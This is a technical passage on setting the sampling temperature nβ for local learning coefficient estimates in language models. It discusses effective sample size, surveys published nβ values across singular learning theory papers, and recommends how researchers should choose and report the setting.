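An effective sample size is a compromise between the two. It is the number of independent observations that would determine a parameter equally well. For the overall mean of m patients with K measurements each, and a correlation ρ between any two measurements of the same patient, it is

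n_eff = mK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

This effective sample size equals the total number of measurements when ρ = 0 and the number of patients when ρ = 1. With 100 patients, ten measurements each and ρ = 0.5, it is 182. The penalty for the mean is then 2.6, compared with 2.3 for n = 100 and 3.5 for n = 1,000.

No single n is right for the whole model, because other parameters can have a different effective sample size. Suppose the study also estimates the effect of a drug that every patient takes for half of the measurements. Each patient then serves as their own control, so differences between patients cancel, and the correlation raises the effective sample size for the drug's effect to mK/(1 − ρ), or 2,000.

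The choice of n matters less for BIC because its penalty depends on log n. If the number of measurements per patient stays fixed as the study grows, counting measurements instead of patients adds only a constant to the penalty, and BIC omits constant terms anyway. Counting tokens instead of contexts likewise adds a constant to the free energy of a language model, λ log 1,023, or about 6.9λ.

The LLC estimator is much more sensitive to n than BIC is, because nβ contains n itself and not only its logarithm. A 1,023-fold error in nβ moves the sampler to a very different height above the minimum. We therefore cannot use the debate about BIC to choose nβ, but effective sample size is useful for judging the noise in an estimate.

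### How many independent tokens a context is worth

If the model's predictive distribution is exactly right, the expected gradient of each token's loss, given all the tokens before it, is zero. Gradients at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens of a text depend heavily on each other. For estimating the parameters, 1,023 predictions in one context are then as informative as the same predictions scored in 1,023 separate texts.

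This argument fails for a model that cannot reproduce the true distribution. Suppose a model underestimates how often legal documents repeat defined terms. It will make the same kind of error at many positions in a contract, and the gradients there will point in similar directions. If the average correlation between positions is 0.001, the 1,023 predictions are equivalent to about 506 independent ones. At 0.01 they are equivalent to about 91, and at 0.1 to about 10.

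One can measure this correlation for the loss differences that enter the estimate. For a sampled parameter, one computes each token's loss minus its loss at w*, then averages these differences within each context. The ratio of the variance of the context averages to the variance between single tokens divided by 1,023 is approximately 1 + 1,022ρ. DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* lists per-token loss storage as a feature of its sampler, so this check may need little extra computation.

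Treating each context's average loss as one observation is simpler, because the variance between contexts already includes any correlation within them. The noise limits on nβ then depend on the number of contexts. If the variance condition is in doubt, nβ should be well below the square root of the number of contexts (about 316 for 100,000 contexts).

The reference loss must also be averaged over enough contexts. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* computes it from eight batches of 32 contexts. If the average loss per context has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of the reference loss is about 0.03 nats. Multiplied by nβ = 30, this adds an error of about 0.9 to the learning coefficient estimate, which is small compared with the paper's estimates in the hundreds. At nβ = 3,000, the same 256 contexts would give an error of about 94.

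### Published settings

Most published values of nβ come from practical experience with the sampler, and none of those below is based on the number of training tokens or contexts.

| Study and model | nβ | Loss | Data used for sampling | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, two-layer language model | 21.7, if n = 100 | Normalization not stated | Validation set from the Pile | β = 1/log 100 |
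| *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, language model | 21.7 | Averaged over positions | Separate text from the Pile | m/log m with m = 100, for a stable sampler |
| Same paper, regression transformer | 66.7 | Squared error, averaged over positions | 1,048,576 generated samples | Sweep over sampler settings |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Pythia models | 30 | Averaged over tokens | The Pile, in contexts of 2,048 tokens | 1/log n judged unsuitable for stable estimates |
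| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, bracket strings | 1.77 | Closing brackets only, divided by all positions | 128 strings of length 128 | One value for every part of the network |

The value 66.7 does not follow the minibatch rule, which would give 148 for the batch size of 1,024. It seems to come from how the paper searched for settings. The search varied half the product of the step size and nβ. With the step size of 0.0003, a round value of 0.01 for that quantity gives nβ = 66.7.

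An nβ of 1.77 cannot come from n/log n for any dataset, because n/log n is never below 2.72 when n is greater than 1. The loss also constrains the posterior less than a multiplier of 1.77 would imply, because only about half of the predicted positions in a balanced string are closing brackets. The multiplier on the average loss per closing bracket is therefore about 0.9.

For the Pythia models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes β = 1/log n as too small for stable estimation. This is puzzling if n is the size of the training corpus, because nβ = n/log n would be far above 30. It makes sense if n is the batch size of 32, which gives nβ = 9.2. The paper doesn't specify which n it uses, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard rule would have raised or lowered nβ.

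Other recent work uses similar numbers. *Patterning* (2026) follows earlier work in using nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for its language models, and calibrates nβ = 100 and γ = 500 for a balanced parentheses task. Larger step sizes made the sampler unstable on that task, so the paper uses a very small step and 5,000 draws per chain. *Patterning in Practice* uses nβ = 300 for a much larger reward model. It uses the samples to calculate susceptibilities, which measure how the posterior responds to small changes in the data.

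A software default can hide the choice of n. In DevInterp's minimal example, the user gets nβ by calling `default_nbeta` on the training data loader. A data loader has both a dataset size and a batch size, which would give very different values of nβ. Anyone who relies on the default should therefore print and report the value it returns.

### What these settings imply

The published values are small enough that the sampler moves far from the trained network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the language model's estimate rose by 57.7 over training. If it started near zero, the networks sampled at the end of training had an average loss 2.7 nats per token above the final checkpoint's. The trained network's loss fell by only 2.1 nats per token between step 900 and the end, so the sampled networks would have been worse on average than the network was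 at step 900.

The estimate may still be useful for detecting stages, because large changes can show in the shape of a wide region around the checkpoint. But it is coarse for the third stage, in which the loss fell by only 0.18 nats.

The Pythia estimates raise the same concern. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, an estimate of 250 at nβ = 30 would mean the sampled networks do about as badly as uniform guessing. The paper reports estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and lists these unrealistic values among the problems with current practice. At this nβ, an LLC in the tens of thousands would require an average excess loss of hundreds of nats, so we cannot tell from the estimates whether the true values are that high.

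The localizing Gaussian limits them further, because it suppresses the contribution of directions with curvature below γ/(nβ), which is 4.6 for the two-layer language model and 10 for the Pythia models.

Estimates at these settings are still informative. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compared them with how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded before its loss rises by 0.5 nats. For each model, the number of rounding levels needed was nearly linear in the LLC estimate over a range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimate tracks something relevant to compression, but weaker evidence that it tracks the learning coefficient, because the number of levels and the estimate both rise during training and the fits leave out some checkpoints.

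Wang and colleagues do not guarantee the values of their estimates, but they expect the ranking of attention heads to be correct. This is reasonable for heads whose estimates differ widely, but the order of heads with similar estimates could depend on nβ.

### Choosing and reporting nβ

The best course for a single-pass language model is to set nβ directly, for a loss averaged over predicted tokens and measured in nats. The height at which the sampler works is a better guide to the value than any count of data. One can choose it as follows:

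1. Decide what difference in loss matters for the question. For a study of training stages, it should be no larger than the smallest change in loss that separates two stages. For a study of compression, it could be the loss that one is willing to give up.
2. Run the estimator at a provisional nβ, such as 30, and divide the estimate by nβ to get the average excess loss.
3. Adjust nβ until the average excess loss is close to the target. The estimate will usually change along the way, so this takes a few rounds.
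4. Check that the estimation data contain enough contexts for that nβ, and that the chains are long enough.
5. Use the final value for every checkpoint and model in the comparison, and repeat the main comparisons at a few other values.

For the two-layer language model, a target of 0.1 nats and an estimate of 58 would give nβ = 580. If the estimate then rose to 100, nβ would have to be 1,000. Keeping nβ well below the square root of the number of contexts would then require several million contexts of fresh text. Fresh text is easy to get for a model trained on each token once, but the chains would also have to be long enough to use it.

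A report of the estimate should contain:

- the value of nβ, and the rule behind it if there was one
- whether the loss is a sum or an average, which positions it includes, and its units
- the context length, the batch size, and the number of contexts used for sampling and for the reference loss
- whether those contexts come from the training data, held-out data or another distribution
- γ, the step size, the number of chains and their length
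- the average excess loss at each checkpoint.

A paper that reports estimates should also state what n means wherever it appears. In the settings table of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), n is the number of SGLD steps, with values from 400 to 2,000. The table also gives γ and the step size but not nβ, so nobody could reproduce the estimates from these three settings alone.

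Choosing nβ by height has two drawbacks. It gives up the standard rule's guarantee that the estimate approaches λ as the data grow, so the result describes the loss landscape at one scale and should not be used to calculate the free energy without evidence of a plateau. The target is also a matter of judgement, so two careful researchers could choose different ones.

Comparing models makes the choice harder, because at the same nβ, a model with an estimate of 1,000 has ten times the average excess loss of a model with an estimate of 100. Matching their average excess losses would require different values of nβ, and the estimates would then no longer describe the same posterior. It is usually better to use the same nβ for every model and set it high enough for the one with the largest estimate.

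Higher values of nβ are also harder to sample. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that a larger nβ makes the estimate more local but restricts the sampler's movement, which increases the random error. It adds that if nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin, making the estimate no longer local. For the largest models, the computing budget may rule out the preferred value. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about three and a half hours on an H200 GPU, with chains of only 100 steps.

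A researcher in that position can still use nβ = 30, which makes the results easier to compare with earlier work. If the losses show that the sampled networks are several nats worse than the trained one, the researcher should report that. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares checkpoints under the explicit hypothesis that its choice of nβ does not distort the comparison. A second run at nβ = 100 on a few checkpoints would take little compute and provide a first test of that hypothesis.
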